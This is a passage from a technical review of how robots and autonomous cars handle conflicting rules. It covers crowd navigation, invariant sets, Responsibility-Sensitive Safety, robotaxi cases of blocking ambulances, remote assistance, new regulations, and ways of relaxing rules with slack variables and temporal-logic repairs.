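1. For each person and for the robot, the software computes a probability distribution over future paths.
2. It multiplies these distributions by a factor that makes any combination of paths less likely if two of them come too close.
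3. It finds the most probable combination of paths for everyone, including the robot.
4. The robot takes the next step of its own path, observes how people move, and repeats the calculation.

Trautman also considered a model in which everyone gives way to the robot, but rejected it because it would make the robot overaggressive and potentially dangerous. In the joint model, evidence that a person isn't making room eventually outweighs the expectation that they will, and the robot goes around them.

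Trautman and Krause evaluated the method on recordings of pedestrians entering and leaving a building, where it did about as well as the pedestrians or better. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested an extended version in 488 runs in a university cafeteria, where a robot had to cross 6 m of floor at lunchtime. A planner without the cooperation model behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the cooperative planner. A simpler planner that only reacted to nearby obstacles failed above 0.55 people per square metre. At nearly 1 person per square metre, the cooperative planner performed about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control.

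These results come from field tests, but the setting was favourable. An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot, which the researchers say probably affected the results. In denser crowds people hardly noticed the original robot, so the team made it bulkier and gave it a sun hat and a tablet for a face. The method also depends on people being willing and able to move. *Frozone* (2020) steers a robot away from areas where it is likely to freeze, which reduces freezing but can't eliminate it without human cooperation. On the blocked street, an oncoming driver could make room for the car, but the truck has broken down and can't move.

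### Designing constraints that stay feasible

The argument for hard constraints is that designers can prevent many of these failures instead of deciding how to compromise when they occur. A penalty for breaking a rule doesn't guarantee that the controller will obey it. If engineers can prove that the controller will always have a plan that obeys the rule, they can keep the rule hard without needing a penalty.

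One way to prove recursive feasibility, meaning that the controller can find a valid plan at every step, is to require every plan to end in a control invariant set. This is a set of safe states in which some input always keeps the system inside the set. After the controller carries out the first step of a plan, the rest is still valid, and adding one input that stays inside the set completes a plan for the new problem. A solution therefore exists at every step. If the input also works against every permitted disturbance, the set is robust control invariant. According to *Formal Synthesis of Control Strategies for Positive Monotone Systems* (2017), requiring plans to end in such a set is sufficient for recursive feasibility, and using the largest one is also necessary.

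For the car approaching the truck, the set contains every combination of speed v and gap g from which the car can still stop, which means g ≥ v²/12. Requiring each plan to end in this set makes even the one-second controller safe. It can keep its speed at a gap of 30 m, but at 22.5 m it has to brake, because another half second at 15 m/s would leave it with no plan that ends in the set.

Whether a car has obeyed a temporal rule such as "respond within ten seconds" depends on what it has already done, so *Formal Synthesis* uses sets of short histories instead of single states. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Time Interval Decomposition* (2022) divides a formula into successive tasks. Each task must end in a state from which the robot can complete the remaining tasks under any permitted disturbance. A delivery robot, for example, must not arrive at its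 first stop with too little charge to reach the second. Raman and colleagues compare their method's long horizon to one long enough that plans meet such an end condition automatically. *Safe-by-Design* (2025) proves recursive feasibility for an approximate form of nonlinear MPC, also using a condition on where plans end.

All these proofs need a model that covers what can go wrong. If the car must be able to stop on a wet road, where it brakes at only 4 m/s², the required gap at 15 m/s rises from 18.75 to 28 m. Unless the car can measure grip, it has to keep the longer gap on dry roads too. For complicated systems, the largest invariant set can be too hard to compute. Engineers then use a smaller one, and the controller avoids some states that are safe.

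Another safeguard is to store a fail-safe manoeuvre with every plan. The car at 15 m/s might plan to hold its speed for half a second and then, if necessary, brake to a stop. Before the car starts this plan, the software checks that the whole 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 m will remain free. Half a second later, it looks for a new plan with its own emergency stop. If it finds none, or runs out of time, the car carries out the stop that was already checked, so a solver failure doesn't leave it without a command.

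This safeguard requires 7.5 m of extra clear road, and it works only if other road users stay within the predicted limits until the car has stopped. It wouldn't have saved the pedestrian who stepped out at 15 m unless the software had allowed for someone appearing there. The car must also stop somewhere acceptable, which may rule out stopping in front of an ambulance.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

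A car in traffic can't protect itself against everything that other drivers might do. If it has cars on all sides on a motorway, for example, it can't prevent one of them from hitting it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) remark in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that a car could avoid such situations altogether only by staying in the parking lot. They developed an alternative at the company Mobileye called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which requires a car never to cause an accident and to allow for reasonable mistakes by others.

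The basic rule for following another vehicle is a minimum safe distance:

d = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)²/(2b) − v′²/(2b′)

The rear car travels at speed v and the front car at v′. The rear car takes time ρ to respond and may accelerate at up to a during that time. It then brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than b′. In the formula for the safe distance, the first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

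If the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car must make the "proper response", which is to accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time and then brake at *b* or harder until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. A proof by induction shows that it never hits the front car. The distance must become unsafe before any collision, and at that moment it is still just long enough for the proper response to prevent one. The car therefore gets from each safe moment to the next without a crash. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) models these rules formally and gives separate safety theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching each other.

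RSS also avoids contradictions by design. Each vehicle ahead sets an upper limit on the car's acceleration, so the car can satisfy all of them by obeying the lowest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that a small change could introduce a conflict. If a car also had to speed up when another vehicle approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate for that vehicle and brake for the one in front. RSS instead makes the driver behind responsible for avoiding a rear collision.

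The guarantee depends on the four parameters. The distances in the table are for two cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with illustrative values of ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and b′ = 8 m/s² unless the table lists a different value.

| Assumption | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| Illustrative values | 83 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or harder | 42 m |
| Front car may brake at up to 10 m/s² | 94 m |
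| Front car may stop instantly | 139 m |

Maierhofer and colleagues' formula for German motorways gave 11 m at this speed, mainly because they assumed both cars could brake almost equally hard. A longer distance protects against more of what the car in front might do, but it also takes up more road and makes other cars more likely to cut in. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and want regulators to help set the values.

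If the front car breaks the assumption, the proof no longer applies. Suppose the rear car keeps 83 m behind and the front car brakes at 10 m/s². If the rear car responds as slowly and gently as the basic rule allows, it would hit the front car at about 9.5 m/s. When another driver fails to respond properly, RSS also requires the car to take evasive action if it can do so without causing another accident. This duty applies only when such a manoeuvre exists, so it can't make the rules infeasible.

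Conflicts are harder to avoid where roads merge or cross. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car between two diverging routes that would have to go straight because of one neighbouring car and follow the curve of the other route because of a second. They add separate definitions and priorities for such places. The RSS proofs cover only collisions, so a designer who adds rules about road markings or deadlines could create new conflicts.

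Another reason the rules are easy to satisfy is that a car can usually comply by slowing down or standing still. In the simplest, single-lane version, a stationary car may not set off unless it has a safe distance ahead, which is 0.66 m with the illustrative values. To comply with RSS, the car waiting 0.5 m behind the broken-down truck would therefore have to stay where it is, with the ambulance still behind it.

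## What stopped robotaxis show about rule conflicts

Driverless taxis have stopped in the way of ambulances. Wu and Lyu cite two cases, one in San Francisco and one in Austin, as examples of deadlock between specifications. Their evidence is press coverage, which describes where the cars stood and for how long but not what the cars' planners computed, so the stops could have several other explanations.

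### Cruise in San Francisco, August 2023

On 14 August 2023, a driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco. *Driverless Taxis Blocked Ambulance in Fatal Accident, San Francisco Fire Dept. Says* (The New York Times, 2023) describes the fire department's report that two Cruise robotaxis had stopped in the right two lanes of a four-lane, one-way street. The department said they delayed the ambulance, which could leave only after someone moved a police vehicle from another lane. The patient died 20 to 30 minutes after reaching hospital. The department counted this among more than 70 cases of automated vehicles interfering with emergency responders.

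Cruise denied that its cars had delayed anyone. Its video appeared to show one car leaving before the crew loaded the patient, and other traffic, including another ambulance, passing to the right of the second car. The patient's ambulance passed the second car about 90 seconds after loading. In a statement printed in KTVU's *San Francisco Fire Department says Cruise cars hindered life-saving efforts*, Cruise said this car had stopped "to yield to first responders who are directing traffic". The AI Incident Database, which reproduces the New York Times report, lists the case under a title stating that later reports cleared Cruise, while the OECD's incident monitor, in *Cruise Robotaxis Block Ambulance, Contributing to Pedestrian Death in San Francisco* (2023), classes it as harm that the cars directly led to.

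Neither side's account resembles Wu and Lyu's example of a car that can't make room without crossing a double yellow line. A one-way street has no such line because it has no oncoming traffic. If Cruise's account is right, the second car stopped because a rule required it to, and it had a permitted plan throughout.

### The San Francisco power cut, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights at major junctions. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) described videos of several cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

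Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains the stalls. The company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. So many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some waited on streets that were already congested. Waymo had introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" early in its deployment. It paused the service during the power cut, and afterwards began giving its cars information about outages so that they would proceed more decisively.

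Such a backlog can grow quickly. In a made-up example, 70 people answer requests that take 30 seconds each, so they can answer 140 a minute. If 200 arrive every minute, the queue grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and a car that joins the queue will wait more than four minutes for an answer.

Waymo has not published the rule its cars follow, but in temporal logic it might look like this:

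G( unsure ⇒ (stopped U confirmed) )

This formula, like "eventually pass the truck", sets no deadline, so a car can stay stopped in a junction for an hour and still satisfy it, even if no other rule conflicts with it.

Before Waymo published its explanation, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested three possibilities in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The power cut might have disabled wireless communication, the cars might have rejected remote workers' recommendations, or Waymo might have managed the queue of requests badly. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Answering requests in order of arrival could leave such a group stuck. Waymo confirmed a backlog in its post but didn't give the number of stalled cars or how long they waited.

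### Waymo in Austin, March 2026

Early on 1 March 2026, a gunman opened fire in central Austin, Texas. About eight minutes after the first emergency call, a Waymo stopped in the middle of a street and blocked an ambulance, an emergency medical services (EMS) commander told city council members at a meeting covered by the Austin Chronicle. The ambulance took another route.

Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reconstructed the episode from a bystander's video. The car was sideways across the road after attempting a U-turn. A police officer scanned a code on its side to contact Waymo and gained access after about 30 seconds. He took nearly another minute to switch off the automated driving and drive the car into a garage. Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes.

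Waymo said the car had immediately begun a U-turn to clear the way and a nearby officer had assisted, as quoted in CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies*. Austin's EMS chief said his crews had reached the scene within 57 seconds and he didn't believe the blockage had affected any patient's outcome. Presumably the blocked ambulance was not the first sent.

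If Waymo's account is accurate, the car detected that it had to make room and planned how to do so, but the plan failed partway through. The manoeuvre may have become infeasible, for example because people or vehicles moved into the space the car needed to finish its turn. The car could equally have stopped because its estimate of its surroundings became too uncertain. A ban on crossing the centre line seems an unlikely cause, since a U-turn normally crosses the middle of the road. Axios wrote that the car "got stuck thinking" while balancing two aims, but didn't attribute this to Waymo or to any data from the car.

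Minutes later, in a second blockage that received less attention, firefighters found four or five Waymos at another junction with ambulances backing up behind them. According to the Austin Chronicle, police and firefighters tried for several minutes to wave the cars through. The cars moved only after responders contacted Waymo's remote assistance. A police lieutenant said that automated vehicles were "complying more with traffic signals than they are with the officers".

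His remark suggests a conflict between two rules, "stop at red" and "follow an officer's directions". An exception to the first rule would resolve it, since officers may overrule traffic lights. But the light cycled several times while the officers were waving, so the cars presumably also stayed put when it was green, which the red-light rule can't explain.

### Rival explanations and how logs could separate them

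On 8 July 2026, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), wrote to developers of driverless vehicles about a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders. Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters. Some had failed to recognise flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. The agency called the inability "to detect and appropriately respond" to such situations a functional insufficiency, and rejected the view that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases".

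Much of this suggests causes other than rule conflicts. If a car hasn't recognised an ambulance, its ambulance rule isn't triggered and so can't conflict with another rule. A lack of permitted plans is also a poor explanation for driving into an emergency scene, since a controller that finds none would normally stop. But the phrase "appropriately respond" is broader, and could cover a car that recognises the ambulance and then finds no acceptable way to make room.

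*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) sorts eleven entries from public reports into failures of perception, planning and control, often giving one entry two labels. It puts the Austin ambulance case under perception and planning. The labels rest on outside accounts like those above, so they are informed guesses about the cause. In one of the clearer cases, several cars pulled over as a precaution during bad weather in Austin in 2024 and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. Those cars carried out their fallback as designed, but stopped in poor places.

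The term for this fallback in the industry standard SAE J3016 is "minimal risk condition". In practice, the car slows down, pulls over if it can, stops and turns on its hazard lights. Tandon and colleagues object that this reduces the risk of a collision by assuming that everyone else can adapt to a stationary vehicle. Smith wants the standard to set minimum requirements for the condition, so that a car can't simply pause in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not.

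Engineers could use the car's logs to tell the explanations apart. They could also replay the recorded scene, changing one thing at a time, to see which change gets the car moving.

| Explanation | What the log would contain | Change that frees the car in a replay |
|---|---|---|
| Perception failure | no ambulance, or no officer's gesture, among the detected objects | label it correctly |
| Missing rule | the ambulance, but no active rule about making room | add the rule |
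| Rule conflict | the ambulance and the active rules, but no plan that satisfies them all | relax one rule |
| Cautious default | a permitted plan to move, which the car rejected in favour of waiting | require less confidence, or make waiting cost more |
| Waiting for remote help | a request without an answer | supply the answer at once |

More than one row can apply to the same stop. For example, a rule conflict might leave the car without a plan, so that it stops, asks for help and waits in a queue. Bystanders would see only a car that doesn't move. A planner that relies mainly on machine learning might not have an explicit list of rules. Its log would then contain no report of infeasibility, even if training had given the planner incompatible aims.

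Outsiders have not been able to run these tests on the Austin case. Waymo told the Austin Chronicle that it had given officials a "detailed and confidential overview" of the event. Wu and Lyu's reading therefore remains possible, though no public evidence confirms it. Waymo attributes the stops during the San Francisco power cut to a queue.

### Remote assistance

Remote assistance refers cases the car can't resolve to a person. Waymo's assistants answer specific questions from the car and offer guidance, but the driving system still plans the movement. An answer can correct a fact, such as whether a bus has its stop signals on, which helps when perception is the problem. It can also approve a manoeuvre that the car wouldn't choose alone. In a true rule conflict, that approval has to release the car from one of its rules, or the planner will still be stuck.

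In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how they use remote workers. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by his office, reports that all seven refused to disclose how often these workers intervene, so nobody outside the companies knows how many potential stoppages people resolve unnoticed. All seven also said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. This is a sensible protection against mistakes, but a car could also reject advice it needs, which is one of the possibilities Smith raised about the power cut.

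Axios reported that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for more than 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Half of them worked in the Philippines, where the average one-way delay was 250 milliseconds, compared with 150 for those in the United States. For a stopped car, that extra tenth of a second matters far less than the wait for a free assistant. If the connection fails or becomes too slow, several companies' cars are designed to enter a minimal risk condition, which again means stopping. Tesla, unlike Waymo, lets its operators drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour.

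The people who assist robotaxis remotely also make mistakes. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described a Waymo in Austin that stopped for a school bus in January 2026 and sent a remote assistant the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reported that Waymo had recalled its vehicles the month before, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes.

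The investigation shows how much a log can explain, because the recorded question and answer together show why the car moved. It also shows why a stop should not always be treated as a fault. Making Waymo's cars less hesitant may reduce stalls like those in the power cut, but a car that proceeds when it should have waited can do more harm than one that blocks a junction. In a March 2026 letter, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) called remote assistants "not inherently unsafe" and a possible safeguard, while asking NHTSA to investigate how companies use them.

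### Stoppages and the crash record

Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026) cites an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study in which Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. This figure doesn't measure how often robotaxis obstruct others, because blocking an ambulance without touching it doesn't count as a crash.

Counts of obstructions are much weaker. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* reports that the news site TechCrunch found at least six emergencies up to March 2026 in which responders had to take control of a Waymo. Austin has logged 248 incidents since 2023, including collisions and near misses, but the city doesn't verify the reports. Neither count gives a rate without the number of emergency scenes that robotaxis passed without trouble. A bill announced by Senator Edward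 J. Markey's office in January 2026 would require companies to report both unplanned stoppages and miles driven.

### New rules for emergencies

Texas has barred its cities from regulating automated vehicles since 2017. Under a state law passed in 2025, companies need authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles, which can suspend or revoke it. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reported that the new regulations require licensing and emergency response plans and strengthen oversight of fleets.

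California's rules are more specific. According to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), companies have had to answer an emergency phone line within 30 seconds since 1 July 2026. They must also direct their cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official message. In March, companies in Austin were also supposed to keep cars about 1,000 feet away from major emergency scenes, but officials said the zone came late and was much too small.

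Most of a second California law, signed on 30 September 2026, takes effect in July 2028. Companies will need enough capacity for their peak number of simultaneous remote sessions, which addresses backlogs like the one during the power cut. They will also have to report obstructions every quarter and send local technicians to move stuck cars. Cities will be able to seek up to $10,000 for each car that blocks emergency operations for more than 30 minutes. The first Austin blockage lasted under three minutes, so it would not have qualified.

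NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* announced work on performance standards and new safety guidance. The Department of Transportation's September 2026 strategy outlines further planned rules but creates no binding duties. A bill introduced in August would set minimum standards for how automated vehicles support emergency responders, though Legal 500 considers it unlikely to advance in the current Congress.

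Most of these measures are meant to keep cars away from emergencies or to remove them quickly. They don't specify whether a car may cross a double line or pass a red light to get out of an ambulance's way. The opinion piece in Streetsblog USA proposes that manufacturers identify in advance where ordinary driving rules may conflict with emergency directions, and demonstrate what their vehicles will do in each case. To do this, a manufacturer would have to decide which rules its cars may break, and by how much.

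## Relaxing rules with repairs and slack variables

The car behind the broken-down truck can get past only if somebody relaxes the clearance rule or the line rule. Engineers can find the conflicting rules and rewrite them at design time, or they can keep the rules and let the controller break them at run time, but penalize it for doing so.

Both approaches use slack variables, which are numbers, never below zero, that measure how far a plan violates a constraint. With slack s, "the gap is at least 0.5 m" becomes "the gap is at least (0.5 − s) m", and a plan with a gap of 0.3 m needs s = 0.2.

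### Finding the rules that conflict

A long specification can turn into thousands of constraints, so knowing only that they have no solution doesn't help an engineer much. Modern mixed-integer solvers can narrow the search by returning an irreducibly inconsistent system, which is a set of constraints that has no solution but becomes solvable if any one of them is removed. The clearance, line and progress rules form such a set, given the width of the street. A speed limit of 50 km/h would not belong to it, because removing the limit wouldn't resolve the conflict.

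Ghosh and colleagues built a repair procedure around such sets:

1. **Detect:** the software turns the formula and the model of the system into a mixed-integer program, and the solver reports that it is infeasible.
2. **Trace back:** the solver returns an irreducibly inconsistent system, and the software traces its constraints to the inequalities in the formula that produced them.
3. **Add slack:** the software adds a slack variable to each constraint that comes from those inequalities. Constraints that describe how the car moves get no slack, since rewriting a formula doesn't change the car.
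4. **Minimise:** the solver looks for a plan with the least total slack, ignoring the original cost function.
5. **Rewrite:** the software changes the numbers in the formula by the amount of slack that the plan needed.

If adding slack does not make the problem feasible, the software returns to the second step. This happens when a specification contains several separate conflicts, for example because a second truck blocks the same street further on. The engineer can also weight each inequality or exclude some from repair.

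### Two repairs for one intersection

The procedure identifies which rules conflict, but it can't determine which of them is wrong. In the intersection example described earlier, the controlled car must accelerate at between 1.5 and 2.5 m/s², and the two cars must never both be within half a metre of the crossing point. The software checks these rules every 0.2 s. Ghosh and colleagues report two possible repairs:

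- **Shrink the forbidden box.** The controlled car's side of the box now begins 0.24 m before the crossing point instead of 0.5 m. The other car's side ends 0.43 m beyond it instead of 0.5 m.
- **Lower the minimum acceleration** from 1.5 to 0.68 m/s², so that the controlled car arrives after the other one has left.

Shrinking the box needs less slack (0.26 + 0.07 = 0.33, compared with 0.82), so it is the better repair by this measure. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the cars will not collide and that the original rule was too strict. But the comparison is between metres and metres per second squared, and it depends on when the software checks the rule.

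If the controlled car accelerates at 1.5 m/s², it is 0.25 m short of the crossing point at 1.0 s, just outside the smaller box. At the next check, at 1.2 s, the other car is 0.44 m past the crossing point and has just left the box. For nearly all of the time between these checks, both cars are inside even the smaller box, and their reference points come within 0.2 m of each other. No permitted acceleration prevents this overlap, but at 0.68 m/s² the reference points stay at least 0.62 m apart. The repair with less slack therefore brings the cars about three times as close.

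A variant of the race example shows how differently a single conflict can be repaired. The other car starts at 0.55 m/s. The rule requires that if the other car starts at 0.5 m/s or faster, the controlled car must always drive at 0.5 m/s or faster. The controlled car starts from rest, so it breaks the rule immediately. Ghosh and colleagues obtain three repairs:

| What the repair changes | New version |
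|---|---|
| The assumption | the rule applies only if the other car starts at 0.56 m/s or faster |
| The required speed | at least −0.01 m/s |
| The time interval | at least 0.5 m/s from 0.6 s onwards |

The new assumption is false for a car that starts at 0.55 m/s, so the controlled car satisfies the rule vacuously. The new speed requirement allows the car to stand still. Only the third version keeps the apparent purpose of the rule, since a car that accelerates at 1 m/s² needs half a second to reach 0.5 m/s. The software finds this version by searching for the longest period in which the plan needs no slack.

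When another driver may act against the controller, the software can also repair a specification by assuming that the driver is less aggressive. It finds driver behaviour that defeats every plan, narrows the assumed range just enough to exclude that behaviour, and tries again. In the race from a standing start, this lowers the other car's assumed maximum acceleration from 2 to about 1.2 m/s². The specification becomes realizable, but a real driver could still accelerate at 2 m/s².

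Ghosh and colleagues prove that their basic procedure finds a smallest repair of the chosen kind whenever one exists. In the worst case, the procedure solves one mixed-integer program for each inequality in the formula. The proof covers the planning problem at a single time step, and "smallest" refers only to the amount of slack. An engineer still has to read the new formula and decide whether it makes sense.

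### Revising formulas without numbers

LTL formulas contain no distances or speeds to adjust, so a repair has to remove conditions. *On the Minimal Revision Problem of Specification Automata* (Kim, Fainekos and Sankaranarayanan, 2014) studies this problem for robots that plan on a finite map. In one example, a robot has to visit areas 2, 3 and 4 in turn and then return to area 1 without entering area 2 again. The planning software enlarges the area to avoid, because a fast robot can stray from its path. The larger area blocks the route back, although the route still looks open on the user's map.

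A specification automaton has conditions such as "not in area 2" on its transitions. Kim and colleagues look for the revision that deletes the fewest of these conditions, without adding states or transitions. They prove that even this restricted problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every instance of it in polynomial time.

Their faster method adapts Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard way of finding shortest paths. It runs in polynomial time and always finds a valid revision if one exists. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, it usually made the fewest possible deletions, but they also give an example where it makes four when three would be enough. This can happen because a deletion counts only once, even if the route needs it again later. In the example, two routes to a halfway point each need two deletions. The algorithm keeps only one of these routes and discards the one whose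 deletions could have been reused later.

Counting deletions also ignores what each condition is for. On the four-cell map of the blocked lane, the car can get past if the engineer deletes either "not in the opposite lane" or "not in the truck's cell". Each repair is one deletion, so the two score the same, even though one lets the car cross the line and the other lets it drive through the truck.

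### Slack during the drive

Engineers can't rewrite every specification in advance, because many conflicts depend on where other road users happen to be. A controller can instead introduce slack each time it plans. In *Feasibility Restoration*, Wu and Lyu take the robustness ρ of each negotiable rule and replace the hard constraint ρ ≥ 0 with:

ρ ≥ −δ, where δ ≥ 0

The solver then looks for the plan with the smallest sum of all the δ's. This minimum is the smallest total violation possible in the current situation. If it is zero, the car can keep every rule.

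Unlike a hard constraint, slack lets a controller compare plans that all break a rule. In the earlier example, a pedestrian stepped out 15 m ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s. In a simple model, the predicted car passes through the pedestrian's position, and the slack is the distance the car travels beyond that point. Full braking at 6 m/s² gives a slack of 3.75 m, and braking at 3 m/s² gives 22.5 m, so the controller brakes fully. The predicted movement is physically impossible, but the slack values rank the two plans correctly.

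How engineers attach slack to a rule determines which violations count. Wu and Lyu use one δ for each rule, and robustness depends only on the worst moment. Once a car has crossed the line by 0.3 m, it can stay there for the rest of the ten seconds without more slack. Ghosh and colleagues use a separate slack variable at each time step, so longer violations require more total slack. With half-second steps, being 0.3 m over the line for eight steps requires 2.4 m of slack in total.

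### Penalties that act like hard constraints

Most controllers add the slack to their ordinary cost function, multiplied by a weight. The car may then break a rule even when it could have kept it. Whether this happens depends on the shape of the penalty as well as its weight, as a problem with a single variable shows:

minimise (x − 2)², subject to x ≤ 1

The best value of x is 2 without the constraint and 1 with the hard constraint. A linear penalty replaces the constraint with a penalty term of w · (x − 1) for any x above 1, and a squared penalty uses m · (x − 1)² instead.

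| Penalty | Weight | Best x | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Linear | 2 or more | 1 | 0 |
| Squared | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Squared | 9 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Squared | 99 | 1.01 | 0.01 |

At x = 1, the original cost falls at a rate of 2 as x increases. A linear penalty with a weight of 2 or more rises at least as fast, so moving past the limit does not reduce the total cost. A squared penalty has a slope of zero at the limit, so a tiny violation adds almost no penalty. The total cost is then lowest at a violation of 1/(1 + m), which is never zero.

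A penalty is exact if it gives the same answer as the hard constraint whenever the hard problem has a solution. An exact penalty lets a car use slack in an emergency without encouraging it to break rules at other times. With a squared penalty, by contrast, a car that is also penalized for arriving late would drive slightly above the speed limit on an empty road, even though it could keep to the limit.

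The weight needed for an exact penalty depends on the situation. If the target in the example were 5 instead of 2, the original cost would fall at a rate of 8 at the limit, so the linear penalty would need a weight of at least 8. A weight that prevents unnecessary violations in light traffic may therefore be too small when the car is far behind schedule. In the heating study, a weight of 2 was too small for an exact penalty, since a weight of 1,000 came closer to keeping the rule. Very large weights, however, can cause the numerical problems that Gerdes and Thornton described.

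Wu and Lyu's first step avoids this choice by minimising slack alone. The controller applies the other objectives only afterwards, to compare plans whose total slack is at or near the minimum. However, the first step still adds together the slack of different rules.

### Dividing the violation in the blocked lane

In the blocked lane, the line rule and the clearance rule share a violation. If the car crosses the line by e metres, where e is between 0 and 0.3, it breaks the line rule by e metres and the clearance rule by 0.3 − e metres, so the total is always 0.3 m.

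| What the controller minimises | Distance over line | Gap to truck |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of violations, equal weights | anything from 0 to 0.3 m | 0.2 to 0.5 m |
| Sum, with clearance weighted 1% more | 0.3 m | 0.5 m |
| Sum, with the line weighted 1% more | 0 | 0.2 m |
| Sum of squares, equal weights | 0.15 m | 0.35 m |
| Sum of squares, with clearance weighted 3 times as much | 0.225 m | 0.425 m |
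| Largest violation (maximum robustness) | 0.15 m | 0.35 m |

With equal linear penalties, every way of dividing the 0.3 m gives the same total penalty, so which one the solver returns may depend on details of its algorithm. Wu and Lyu acknowledge that plans with the same minimum slack can lead to different behaviour. If the weights differ by even 1%, the whole 0.3 m goes to the slack variable with the smaller weight. The outcome is therefore very sensitive to the weights, which few engineers could justify to that accuracy.

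Squared penalties respond more gradually to the weights, but they divide the violation between the two rules, as does maximising robustness. With equal weights, both methods make the car cross the line by 0.15 m and pass 0.35 m from the truck, although it could have kept either rule completely. A police officer who objects to a car 0.3 m over a double line would probably also object to one 0.15 m over. Squaring makes more sense for rules where a large violation is disproportionately dangerous, such as a minimum following distance.

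The table assumes that the car passes the truck. If the car waits instead, it falls 12 m short of its goal. Measured in metres, this shortfall is much larger than 0.3, so minimising the sum makes the car pass. As with robustness, measuring progress in kilometres would reverse the choice.

### Relaxing deadlines

Relaxing a distance is useless for some tasks. A robot arm that has to pick up a part from a fixed place achieves nothing by stopping 0.3 m away, but picking it up late may be acceptable. *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis* (Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2022) therefore keeps the positions in a formula and changes the times. The method lengthens the interval of an "eventually" task, so the robot may do the task early or late, and shortens the interval of an "always" task.

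The user sets a tolerance, which limits the change to a given share of the original interval. Each task's score is its change divided by the largest permitted change. A task on time scores 0, and a task that would need more than that scores 1 and drops out of the specification. For tasks joined by "and", the controller minimises the average score.

In a simulation, a robot has to visit region A, stay in region C for a while and then visit region B. It can't do all of this on time. With the largest tolerance equal to the length of each interval, the method finds these changes:

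| Task | Original interval | Relaxed interval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit A | 32–42 s | 28–42 s | 4/11 = 0.36 |
| Stay in C | 47–67 s | 53–67 s | 6/21 = 0.29 |
| Visit B | 77–87 s | 77–89 s | 2/11 = 0.18 |

The denominators are 11 and 21 because each interval includes both endpoints. The robot visits A four seconds early, enters C six seconds late and reaches B two seconds late, and the average score is 0.277.

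Buyukkocak and Aksaray compared this with maximising time robustness, which measures how far a movement could shift in time before the formula's truth value changed. Time robustness depends on the worst task, so reducing delays in other tasks doesn't improve it. Its two versions produced average scores of 0.465 and 0.461. The solver took 1,119 s and 633 s for them, compared with 39 s for the new method. All three times are far too long for a car that replans every half second, but 39 s may be acceptable for a robot whose mission is planned in advance.

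Extending the progress deadline in the blocked lane from 10 to 20 s would help if a tow truck removed the obstacle after 15 s. If the obstacle stays, the extra time doesn't help because the street is still too narrow. The controller could instead shorten the interval of the clearance rule, but the rule would then allow any gap, and even a collision, during the time it no longer covers. Wu and Lyu similarly object that changing only the times doesn't capture partial violations in space.

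### Dropping tasks

Sometimes dropping one task is better than delaying all of them. In another simulation by Buyukkocak and Aksaray, a robot that moves along a line has three tasks:

- stay at position 5 or beyond from 15 to 25 s;
- reach −5 or below at some time between 35 and 45 s;
- return to 5 or beyond at some time between 75 and 85 s.

The method drops the first task, and the robot completes the other two on time. The dropped task scores 1 and the others score 0, so the average score is one third. Maximising time robustness instead makes the robot attempt the first task however late it is, which delays the other two, and the robot fails all three.

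Averaging gives all tasks equal weight, so the robot would drop a safety rule as readily as a delivery. Scores of 0.6 on two tasks add up to 1.2, which is more than the penalty of 1 for dropping a single task. If dropping a rule about keeping away from people allowed the robot to do both tasks on time, the robot would get a better average score by dropping it.

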